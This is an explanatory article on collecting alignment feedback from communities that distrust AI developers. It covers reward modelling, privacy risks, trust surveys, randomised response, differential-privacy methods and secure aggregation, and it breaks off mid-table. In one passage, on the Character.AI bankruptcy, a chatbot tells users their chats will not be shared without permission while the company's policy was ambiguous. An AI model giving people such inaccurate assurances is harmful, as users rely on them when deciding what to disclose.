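# Collecting alignment feedback from communities that do not trust the AI developer

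## What alignment feedback is and why some communities withhold it

Alignment feedback is people's judgements about how an AI model should behave. It can be a choice between two answers, a rating, a written principle or a recommendation. Developers, the companies that train the models, depend on it. Training on internet text teaches a model little beyond how to continue text. Developers then use people's judgements to train it to answer questions, refuse some requests and take a certain tone on subjects where people disagree.

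On those last subjects, it matters a lot whose judgements they are. Feedback shapes how a model answers questions about religion, abortion or policing for millions of people, and some groups are not willing to give it. A religious minority, an association of undocumented workers or a network of trans people may want to keep its opinions from a large technology company. Its members may refuse outright or answer only the harmless questions, and the developer then trains the model on everyone else's feedback. The practical problem is how to learn what such a community thinks without raw access, meaning the ability to read an individual's answers or link them to that person.

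### From a comparison to a model's behaviour

Usually, a person reads a prompt and two of the model's answers, then picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. The developer uses thousands of these labels to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The reward should be higher for answers that people would like more.

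Labels contain choices and no numbers, so the fitting needs a rule to connect the two. Developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. When many people judge the same pair, the best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 74 people in 100 prefer B, B leads by ln(74/26), or about 1.05.

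The developer next trains the main model against the reward model. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the main model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people judged. Without the penalty, training tends to find strange text that scores highly and pleases nobody. In symbols, the procedure maximises the average of

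r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, π₀(y|x) the probability that the original model gave to it, and β the price of drifting away.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. The optimal solution to the problem above has a known formula, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, as β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The developer can therefore train the main model directly on the labels, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The labeller's task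 stays the same, because the developer still needs to know which answer the person preferred.

The other way to give feedback is to write principles. People agree on rules for the model, and a model then uses those rules to compare answers, producing labels that humans would otherwise have given. Anthropic took principles from members of the public in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, and OpenAI has asked for public input on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Writing a principle reveals less about a person than giving a long series of labels. It also leaves more to interpretation, because the model has to apply a rule such as "respect religious belief" to cases that the people who wrote it never saw.

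### What one label can reveal

A user might tell an AI model that he no longer believes in Islam, that his family expects him at Friday prayers, and that he does not know what to do. One answer helps him plan how to tell his family that he has left the faith. The other suggests that he keep attending and discuss his doubts with the imam. Either answer could be reasonable, and a developer has good reason to ask which one Muslims prefer. But leaving Islam is a crime in several countries, and in many more places people who leave can lose their families.

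Suppose one member in ten of a congregation has privately stopped believing, and that 80% of those members would pick the first answer, compared with 20% of everyone else (these figures are invented). By Bayes' rule, when an observer sees a member pick the first answer, the probability that this member has lost his faith rises from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. After three such comparisons, all answered the same way, it is 88%, provided that the answers are independent among believers and among non-believers. People who label for a developer usually judge far more than three pairs. The inference also does harm when it is wrong, and after a single label, more than two thirds of the people under suspicion are believers who thought the first answer was kinder.

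Developers usually collect other data along with a label. When a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may store the entire related conversation as part of the feedback. This is in the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that keeps before-and-after copies of company policies. Under the same policy, Anthropic uses material that people report through its feedback tools to improve its models, even if they have opted out of training.

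Members who see the risk can stay away or give the safe answer, and either choice distorts the result. If all 100 members of the invented congregation answer honestly, 26 choose the first answer and 74 the second, which gives a reward gap of 1.05 in favor of the second. If the ten doubters stay away, the count is 18 to 72 and the gap grows to 1.39. If they take part and all pick the safe second answer, the count is 18 to 82 and the gap is 1.52. The developer cannot tell from the labels which of these three cases occurred.

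### What a developer holds when it does the asking

Anthropic Interviewer is a well-documented example of a developer collecting views itself. It is a version of Claude that works through a set list of questions and adapts its follow-up questions to the replies. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they would want AI to do for them and how its development could go against their values. Their replies are alignment feedback in the broad sense, though participants did not choose between two answers. Classifiers built on Claude sorted the transcripts, a small team of researchers analysed de-identified responses, and staff checked quotations by hand for identifying details before publishing them.

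Anthropic said it would keep the contents of those December interviews for up to five years and use them for research and to improve its models. It also promised to separate the responses from user IDs, such as email addresses, whenever its product or research teams read the responses directly.

Different terms cover sessions since 23 March 2026. Anthropic now collects responses together with account data, timestamps and session identifiers, and staff "with a need to know" can see all of it. The Trust and Safety team may review sessions flagged by the company's systems. If a person takes part in several studies, Anthropic may analyse their responses together to see how their views change. It may also share the data with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the choices the person makes during the session. A supplementary Anthropic policy lists model training among the permitted purposes.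 Neither document repeats the December promise to separate responses from the user ID during review.

These terms are fairly candid for a consumer product, and participants can read them beforehand. But every protection in them is a promise about how people with access to the raw data will behave. Evidently, 80,508 account holders found that acceptable. Anthropic cautions that they were active users who already found Claude worth using, and 67% of them viewed AI positively. About 13% were worried about surveillance or privacy (17% in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia). The sample could not include people who would never open an account with the company.

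### How common the distrust is

Between 17 and 23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from its standing panel, chosen to represent the adult population. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that about six in ten are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively. About seven in ten expect AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expect it to make that information more secure. Roughly half of adults never use a chatbot. Most of these non-users give lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about data privacy and accuracy.

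Anthropic (2026), itself an AI developer, commissioned a much larger survey for a series it calls the Anthropic Public Record. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel and weighted their answers to census figures. The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points. Only 15% said they trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic has little to gain from exaggerating distrust of AI companies. If anything, the true level of trust may be lower, because a volunteer panel misses people who avoid surveys.

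The same survey gives developers reason for caution when they gather feedback from their customers. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and in private life. These heavy users are easier to recruit, but they trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did, and they were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated. Even so, 74% of them wanted government involved in AI, close to the 71% of all respondents who did. The survey did not cover whether they would also agree with others about how a model should talk to a doubting Muslim.

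Distrust in the United States also varies with income and age. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses Morning Consult polling on net trust, the share of people who trust something minus the share who distrust it. Net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly was +11 among adults earning over $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%.

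Trust in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is generally higher outside the English-speaking countries. Morning Consult tracks it in 28 countries. The average score for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia was 9.7, roughly 30 points below the average for the rest. Nigeria scored 80.4 and India 72.5. But the Netherlands (10.0), Sweden (10.5) and Russia (12.7) all scored below the United States (18.0), which does not quite fit Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is almost entirely confined to the rich English-speaking world. Wealth may explain more than language does, as an older survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG suggests. The university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes the survey, which reached over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024. Melbourne Business School's article of the same title reports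 that three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced ones.

People can like a chatbot without trusting its maker with their answers. Other countries' lead over Britain is smaller on personal data. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 37% of Britons trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, and the average over 32 countries is only 47%. National averages also hide the views of the groups that matter most here. A score of 80 for Nigeria doesn't show how a religious or sexual minority there feels about giving its views to an American company.

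People can distrust AI developers and still care how AI is developed. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered US voters in which supporters of both parties wanted the public to decide the future of AI development. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll, so its wording may have encouraged this result. Still, the result is consistent with the Anthropic survey, which found that many people want influence over AI and do not want AI companies to exercise it on their behalf.

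### Four fears

General surveys measure overall attitudes, but communities tend to have more specific reasons for distrust, with a history behind them. Queer in AI, an organisation of queer AI researchers, sets out its reasons in *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021). The paper argues that trust in AI developers "has been lost, or was never present in the first place", and cites a record of excluding marginalised groups from building and overseeing the technology. One of its examples is the Google system that labelled Black people as "gorillas" in 2015. Such accounts and the surveys point to four fears that call for different remedies, so a mechanism that settles one may do nothing for another.

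**Some people fear being identified.** Like the doubting Muslim in the example, they worry that somebody will connect their answers to their names. Ashwin and colleagues treat privacy as the foundational requirement for trans and queer people, because exposure can bring physical violence and digital threats. They want data collection to be opt-in, and people to be able to change or delete their data later. They also want gender left out as a category unless users have agreed to a specific purpose. Removing names doesn't fully protect people, because in a small community a few unusual opinions, or a turn of phrase in a free-text comment, can identify someone.

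**The data passing to others.** A person may trust the developer's present staff and still worry about who will get the data next. A thief can steal it, a court can demand it, and a company can sell it. For example, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license substantially all of its assets. Forty-two attorneys general objected. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to risk scores if the company had flagged the user.

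The company had assured those users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it replied that nothing would be shared without their permission, according to a court filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The Justice Department office that filed it called the actual policy "ambiguous", asked for a privacy ombudsman, and appointed one in November.

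On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that the deal excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. The attorneys general had complained that the terms proposed before the auction would free the buyer from the old privacy policy and from any duty to honour deletion requests. They also noted that the bidder was formed one day before Character.AI chose its opening bid, and that the contract named no parent company. As of 5 December 2026 the court had not approved the sale, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

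Few of Character.AI's users would have thought of their chats as feedback, but the case is still relevant to feedback because training datasets and the models themselves were among the assets for sale. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has already learned from it. US regulators have made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data in two earlier cases, but only well after the harm. Anthropic's policy, in the copy that ConductAtlas holds, similarly states that the company will disclose personal data in a merger or bankruptcy. The company may also share data with government authorities when it believes in good faith that the law requires it.

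A community may fear that its results will be used against it, even if no individual member can be identified. Suppose a newspaper reports that a quarter of the invented congregation's members favour helping people to leave the faith. A hostile ministry could use that figure, as could rival clerics or a political campaign looking for arguments that would split the community. Laughlin reports that 30% of US adults agree that AI companies' products have been or will be used for mass surveillance. Cryptography does little to address the fear that group results will be misused, because the group's total is what the developer wants and what the privacy technology is designed to deliver. Protection has to come from rules about who may use the result and for what, or from the community's power to keep a finding to itself.

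**Being ignored.** A third of US adults in Laughlin's data agree that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about the risks of AI, and only 13% agree that the companies respond quickly when their products cause harm. Ashwin and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that takes a community's time and knowledge but gives it no influence. They recommend paying people for the work, explaining how their involvement counted, and documenting the harms that come to light. A community that expects to be ignored has good reason to stay away even if its privacy is fully protected, because it would take on some risk and effort for no return. Addressing this fear can also make the others harder to address. Proving that someone's answer counted requires a record connecting the answer to the model, which people afraid of being identified don't want to exist.

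### Where each mechanism moves the trust

Five mechanisms let a developer learn from a community without collecting its raw answers, though all of them still require participants to trust somebody or something. Randomising adds random error to each answer on the person's own device. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of many messages. In federated fine-tuning, each device adjusts its own copy of the model and sends back the changes. A data trust is an independent body with a legal duty to manage data for the people it comes from. A deliberative assembly is a group, often chosen by lot, that studies a question and agrees on recommendations.

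| Mechanism | What the developer sees | Whom or what participants must trust instead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising answers at the source | Each person's message, which may be false with a known probability | The software on their own device, and whoever sets the amount of noise |
| Secure aggregation | The total over many people | The protocol and its code, and enough of the other parties not to collude; in versions that rely on protected hardware, the chip's maker |
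| Federated fine-tuning | Model changes from each device, or only their sum if secure aggregation is added | The training software on the device, and the assumption that model changes do not give the answers away |
| Independent data trust | Whatever the trustees agree to release | The trustees, their funders and security staff, and the courts that enforce their duty |
| Deliberative assembly | The recommendations, with whatever reasons and vote counts the assembly publishes | The organisers who select members and brief them, the facilitators, and the other members in the room |

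## Randomising answers before they leave the person

People can protect a sensitive answer by sending a false one some of the time. If everyone does this at random and at a known rate, nobody can rely on any single answer, but the total still shows what the group thinks. Stanley Warner proposed this method, called randomised response, in 1965. According to *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024), he designed it for surveys in which people lie because the truth might incriminate them. The method suits preference labels well because each has only two possible values.

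### How a phone changes an answer

Suppose the developer uses an app to ask the invented congregation which of two answers to the doubting Muslim is better. As before, 26% of members prefer the first answer, which helps him tell his family, and 74% prefer the second. When a member taps his choice, his phone draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below e^ε / (e^ε + 1), where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, the phone sends his true choice. Otherwise it sends the opposite. It then deletes the true choice. At ε = 1 the phone sends the true choice 73% of the time. At ε = 0 it is equally likely to send either answer, so the message reveals nothing about his choice.

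This procedure satisfies local differential privacy. Let R(y) be the message that a device sends when the true answer is y. The guarantee holds if, for any two answers y and y′ that a person might have given and for every possible message s,

P(R(y) = s) ≤ e^ε · P(R(y′) = s)

So no message can be more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. At ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7, and randomised response reaches it, since 73% divided by 27% is about 2.7. Randomised response is also the best available procedure for answers with two possible values, as *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025) notes.

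By Bayes' rule, the definition means that one message can multiply or divide an observer's odds that a member chose the first answer by at most e^ε, whatever the observer knew beforehand. An observer who knows the 26% figure and receives "first" from a member's phone at ε = 1 should put the chance that he really chose it at 49%. The chance that he has lost his faith rises from 10% to 16%, whereas his unrandomised answer would raise it to 31%.

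A member can randomise an answer without a phone by rolling a die in private, telling the truth on 1 to 4 and giving the opposite answer on 5 or 6. The member then tells the truth two thirds of the time, which corresponds to an ε of 0.69. This method is slow and only works if people follow the rule, but someone who distrusts the developer's app can see for themselves where the protection comes from.

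### Correcting the total

The developer receives a distorted count. It knows how often phones flip answers, though, so it can work backwards. Suppose 1,000 members take part at ε = 1 and 260 of them prefer the first answer. On average 190 of those 260 phones send "first", and so do 199 of the other 740, which makes 389. If nobody had preferred the first answer, flipping alone would have produced 269 such messages, so the developer subtracts 269 and has 120 left. That is still too low, because each member who prefers the first answer raises the expected count by only 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The developer divides by 0.46, or equivalently multiplies by

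c = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1, c is 2.16, and multiplying 120 by c gives back the 260 if the figures are left unrounded. Researchers call this correction "shifting and scaling".

A real count will differ from 389 by chance, and the scaling enlarges that difference too. In an evenly divided community, the standard error of the estimated share is c times as large as it would be with true answers. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so the developer has to recruit c² (about 4.7) times as many people for the same precision. The factor is larger when opinion is lopsided. For a true share of 26% it is 5.8, because ordinary sampling error is smaller there while the flipping adds the same amount of noise as in an even split.

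At ε = 0.5 the phone sends the truth only 62% of the time. The developer expects 441 "first" messages, subtracts 378 and multiplies by 4.08. The estimate still averages 260, but the developer now needs almost 17 times as many people.

| Privacy budget | How often the phone sends the truth | Chance that a member whose phone sent "first" chose it | Scaling factor c | 95% margin of error with 1,000 people | People needed to match 1,000 true answers |
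|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 1 | ±2.7 points | 1,000 |
| ε = 2 | 88% | 72% | 1.31 | ±3.8 points | 1,720 |
| ε = 1 | 73% | 49% | 2.16 | ±6.5 points | 4,680 |
| ε = 0.5 | 62% | 37% | 4.08 | ±12.6 points | 16,670 |

The margins apply to a true share of 26%, and the last column assumes an even split. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) explains that when the privacy budget ε is small, the number of people needed grows with 1/(ε²α²), where α is the error the developer will tolerate. Halving either ε or α quadruples that number. A large national community can supply the extra people more easily than a single congregation.

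For the same ε, randomising replaces the true answer more often on a rating scale than on a two-option question. With K options, a common version of the method sends the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses this rule for questions with several possible answers. At ε = 1, it sends the true answer 48% of the time on a four-point scale and 23% of the time on a ten-point scale. A developer who plans to randomise should therefore use two-option questions where it can.

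### From a corrected total to a reward model

The congregation's true labels give a reward gap of 1.05 in favour of the second answer. If the developer ignored the noise at ε = 1, it would fit its reward model to 611 messages favouring the second answer and 389 favouring the first, and find a gap of only 0.45 in the same direction. Correcting for the noise gives an estimate that centres on 1.05.

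The estimate of the gap is still imprecise. With 1,000 people, its 95% range is about 0.73 to 1.42. That range includes 1.39, the figure obtained when the congregation's doubters stayed away, so at this sample size the noise can distort the estimate as much as their absence did. With 10,000 people, the range narrows to between 0.94 and 1.16. Recruiting more people does not correct the figure if the doubters keep staying away.

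In practice developers rarely ask 1,000 people about the same pair. They pool labels from many different pairs, so they have to build the correction into the training itself. Write Δ for the reward gap r(A) − r(B), and let y be 1 if the person preferred A and 0 if the person preferred B. Under Bradley and Terry's formula, engineers fit the reward model by maximising the sum, over all labels, of

y · Δ − ln(1 + e^Δ)

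Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, keep this expression and replace y with a shifted and scaled version of the noisy label z:

(z − 1/(e^ε + 1)) · c

At ε = 1, a message of "A" counts as 1.58 and a message of "B" as −0.58. These values average out to the true label. The expected value is 0.73 × 1.58 − 0.27 × 0.58 = 1 if the person preferred A, and 0.27 × 1.58 − 0.73 × 0.58 = 0 if they preferred B. With enough labels, the reward model therefore receives the same training signal as it would from true ones.

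Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, had already devised a corrected loss of this kind and worked out how accurate it is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the text, which could come from the last layer of a language model. With n randomised labels from honest participants, the error in the estimated weights is at most proportional to

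c · √(d/n)

plus a small term that the analyst can control. They also proved a lower bound: any method that sees only locally private labels must suffer extra error of the order of √(d/n) / (e^ε − 1). No cleverer algorithm can make the cost of the noise disappear. The result describes how error grows and shrinks, and it cannot tell a developer how many labels to collect, because the bound contains a constant that rises exponentially with the range of the rewards. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data only.

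Zhou and colleagues extend the analysis from the reward model to the final model, whether it is trained with a reward model or by direct preference optimisation. With honest labels, the final model's shortfall carries the same factor c in both cases. Direct preference optimisation needs labels that cover the answers of every model it might produce, while a suitably cautious reward-model method can work with narrower coverage. The proofs again assume simple linear models, but the team also ran experiments on GPT2-large, an old and small language model.

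A developer can also leave the labels unchanged and account for the flipping in the probability formula. If P is the reward model's probability that a person prefers A, the probability of receiving "A" at ε = 1 is 0.27 + 0.46 · P, and engineers can fit the model using this formula. Chowdhury and colleagues could prove that this approach works, but only for values of ε that are large compared with the range of the rewards. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) removed this restriction by showing that the approach reaches a near-optimal rate at every value of ε. Developers can therefore use either correction, as long as they don't train on the noisy labels as if they were true.

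The guarantee improves further if we measure success by what developers actually train for, which is reward minus the penalty for drift. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) prove in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that the shortfall on this measure falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels, compared with 1/√n in the earlier results on reward alone. Four times as many labels therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter rather than a half. The rate is faster because the penalty gives the objective a curved peak, near which a small error in the reward lowers the objective by only about the square of that error.

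The noise still makes each label less informative. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, n randomised labels are as informative as n/c² unrandomised ones, so 1,000 labels count as about 214 at ε = 1 and 60 at ε = 0.5. They also prove that no method can beat the 1/n rate under the same conditions, and they extend the approach to training in which the developer keeps collecting new labels as the model changes.

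All of these results take participants to be honest. The correction multiplies deliberately false messages as well, which makes manipulation a separate problem.

### One person, many answers

Every ε so far has covered a single answer. If a person sends m answers with a budget of ε each, the total can reach mε, because the factors e^ε multiply. Twenty answers at ε = 1 allow an observer's odds to shift by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is almost no guarantee.

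That is the worst case, in which every answer points to the same secret. The congregation example is milder. Three true labels that all point to lost faith make it 88% likely, but doubters don't always choose the first answer, so an observer would typically need true labels from about five equally revealing questions to gather that much evidence. If the labels were randomised at ε = 1, he would need about 26 questions. Randomising is a real improvement for someone who answers five questions, but a regular labeller who judges hundreds of pairs would still be exposed.

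Asking the same question repeatedly is even more dangerous. If the phone adds fresh noise each time, the more common answer after 25 repetitions matches the person's true answer more than 99% of the time. The phone should store its first noisy answer and resend it whenever the question is repeated.

User-level privacy protects everything a person contributes. The simplest way to provide it is to divide the privacy budget, ε, among that person's answers. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) analysed this method for reward models. If n people give m labels each, the error is roughly proportional to √m / (ε√n), so asking each person more questions makes the result less accurate.

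Suppose 1,000 people are asked 20 questions, and each person has a total privacy budget of 1. If everyone answers every question, each answer gets a budget of 0.05 and a phone sends the true answer only 51% of the time. The 1,000 messages on a question then give less information than one true answer. If each phone instead picks one question at random and uses the whole budget on it, every question gets about 50 messages, which give as much information as around 11 true answers. That is still not many, but it is 17 times better. A developer that wants this mechanism to protect people strongly should ask many people one question each, which is very different from how paid labellers work today.

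*Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) shows that the total privacy loss from k randomised responses grows roughly with ε√k, rather than kε, if one accepts a small probability that the guarantee fails. This helps somewhat when a person sends many very noisy answers, but hardly at all for 20 answers at ε = 1.

Zhang and colleagues' own solution, AUP-RLHF, does much better than splitting the budget, and its error falls as people give more labels. It averages each user's influence on a training step, removes outliers and adds noise to the result. But it does this with the true labels, so whoever trains the model has to hold them.

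### Who adds the noise

For a community that distrusts the developer, the most important difference between the methods is whether the developer receives people's true labels. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending the label, so the developer never has the true one. In the central model, the developer collects the true labels and adds noise during training, so that people who later examine the trained model cannot work out what anyone said. Both methods are called "differential privacy" and both have an ε, but a promise of "ε = 1" means very different things in the two cases.

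Developers have a good technical reason to prefer the central model, in which the developer holds the true answers. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the extra error from privacy falls in proportion to 1/n in the central model and 1/√n in the local model, where n is the number of labels. With 100 times as many labels, the extra error falls a hundredfold in the central model and tenfold in the local model.

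The strongest recent results for large models come from the central side. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, introduced PrivDPO in August 2026. It relies on a convenient fact about direct preference optimisation. The text of the two answers alone fixes the line along which a training example can move the model, and the preference label only determines how far along that line the model moves and in which direction. Let ψ be the size of the step that ordinary training would take towards the preferred answer. PrivDPO replaces it with

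- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

A value below zero moves the model the wrong way, but the average is exactly ψ.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on a public set of 161,000 dialogues with human preferences, collected by Anthropic. They measured how often the trained model ranked the preferred answer higher on dialogues it had not seen. For a version of the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary training reached 64.8%. At ε = 1, PrivDPO reached 63.6% and randomised response 60.3%. At the stricter ε = 0.5, PrivDPO fell to 59.4% and randomised response to 58.6%.

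Larger models did better with PrivDPO. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 65.2% at ε = 0.5, compared with 55.5% for randomised response. Another model, GPT-4.1, also compared the smaller models' answers on the same dialogues at ε = 0.5. It chose PrivDPO's answers over those of randomised-response models in 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the model, and over those of ordinarily trained models in 40% to 49%. Most of the figures come from a single training run, though results varied little in trial repetitions.

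PrivDPO also stopped the models from memorising labels. Ordinary training gave an attacker an advantage of almost 10 percentage points in guessing preferences from the training set, beyond what the model had learned about preferences in general. The advantage was 0.01 points with PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 and 0.17 points with randomised response.

All of this protects people from an outsider who obtains the trained model or its intermediate versions. The algorithm takes the true labels as its input, so the doubting Muslim's answer would still be stored on the developer's servers, where an employee, a thief or a court could get it.

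Still, the comparison makes randomised response look worse than it has to. Jiang and colleagues trained on the flipped labels without any correction, which shrinks the reward gap. They argue that simple post-processing of flipped labels cannot remove this bias, but Zhou and colleagues' corrected loss does remove it. When this loss is applied to labels that phones have already flipped, each training step takes one of the two values that PrivDPO uses, with the same probabilities. At ε = 1, these values are ψ + 0.58 with probability 73% and ψ − 1.58 with probability 27%.

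The two procedures are therefore statistically identical for one pass through the data, so a developer that never sees a true label should be able to match PrivDPO's accuracy. Flipping labels on the phone also lets the developer reuse the noisy labels for any number of passes, whereas PrivDPO draws new noise and uses more of the privacy budget on each pass.

The developer would also have to change the step before direct preference optimisation, in which engineers usually train the model to imitate the preferred answers. Noisy labels don't reliably show which answers those are, so the developer could instead train on both answers in each pair equally, as Jiang and colleagues do.

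Several other recent methods also leave the true answers with whoever collects them. Qi and colleagues align models with responses to the World Values Survey, an international study that covers subjects such as religion, politics and gender. They apply randomised response only after the true answers have been collected and combined into one typical answer per question for each group. Accuracy approaches that of ordinary training as the privacy budget, ε, nears 10, but at ε = 9 the method is expected to change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels.

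*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the prompt and both answers, as well as the label, by adding noise while training the reward model. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) uses private data to create a set of artificial preferences that others can train on. In both cases, a trusted party works with the original records.

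| Method | Where the noise enters | What it covers | Who can read the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues (local version), Zhou and colleagues, Weng and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | On the person's device | Each label | Only the person |
| PrivDPO, by Jiang and colleagues | In each training step | Each label | The developer |
| AUP-RLHF, by Zhang and colleagues | In each training step | All of a person's labels | The developer |
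| Qi and colleagues | After somebody has combined the answers | The group's combined answer to each question | Whoever combines them |
| Cho and Sun | During reward-model training | Prompt, both answers and label | The developer |
| Gao and Yang | While creating artificial data | Prompt, both answers and label | Whoever holds the original data |

Only the methods in the top row protect people from the developer. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a November 2026 survey, makes the same distinction between the two versions of Chowdhury and colleagues' method. Randomising at the user's end protects against the server, while the central version requires users to trust the server with their raw labels. There is less evidence for the local methods than for PrivDPO. It consists mainly of proofs, with experiments on synthetic labels or existing datasets that researchers randomised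 themselves. These experiments are a fair test of the statistics, but they can't show whether a distrustful community would install the app and answer honestly.

### What the developer can still see

Randomised response hides one bit of information, but a lot of unprotected data can be sent with it. Chowdhury and colleagues leave prompts unprotected because they assume the prompts come from public collections. That assumption is reasonable when a developer sends everyone the same prepared questions, but it fails when people rate answers in their own conversations, as they do with a thumbs-up button.

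Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about changing his medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt doesn't include his name, but few people fit the description. Randomly flipping his thumbs-up would protect only his rating, which is the least sensitive part of the record. If a community wants to use this mechanism, its members should judge prepared comparisons that contain no information about the person answering.

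For a similar reason, this method can't protect free text. The device needs a fixed list of possible answers so that it can choose a false one, and no such list exists for a written comment or a proposed principle. A developer that adds a box labelled "Why did you prefer this answer?" undoes the protection for everyone who fills it in. Randomised response therefore works for preference labels and short ratings, but much less well for feedback that lets people explain themselves or raise something the developer hadn't thought of.

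The noise also doesn't hide that somebody took part. Qi and colleagues distinguish protecting a label from protecting the presence or absence of a whole record. This may not matter in a general survey. But if the developer sends the questions only to a network of trans people or an association of undocumented workers, any reply suggests that the sender belongs to that group.

The developer's server can also log each message's IP address, time and device type, and an app that requires an account can attach a name. None of this affects ε, which describes only the content of the message. To hide who is sending, a community needs a further safeguard, such as an independent relay that strips out addresses before passing messages on, and must then trust the relay's operator not to share its records with the developer.

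## Adding up encrypted answers so that only the total is seen

Randomised response protects people by making every answer unreliable, so the developer has to recruit more people to compensate. But to find out how many members of the congregation prefer the first answer, the developer only needs a total. Secure aggregation lets the developer see that total without seeing any individual answer. Nobody has to send a false answer, so the total can be exact.

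The developer can also train on totals alone, because the fitted reward gap for a pair of answers depends only on how many people preferred each one. But it can't link a person's choices across questions, so it can't tell, for example, whether the people who chose the first answer to one question also chose the first answer to the next.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three members, Amina, Bilal and Yusuf, answer 1, 0 and 1, where 1 stands for the first answer. They calculate modulo 10, keeping only the last digit of a sum and adding 10 to a negative result until it is between 0 and 9. Each pair secretly agrees on a random digit, called a mask. Amina and Bilal share 4, Amina and Yusuf share 7, and Bilal and Yusuf share 2. One person in each pair adds the mask to their answer and the other subtracts it.

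| Person | True answer | Masks | Result | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | +4 +7 | 12 | 2 |
| Bilal | 0 | −4 +2 | −2 | 8 |
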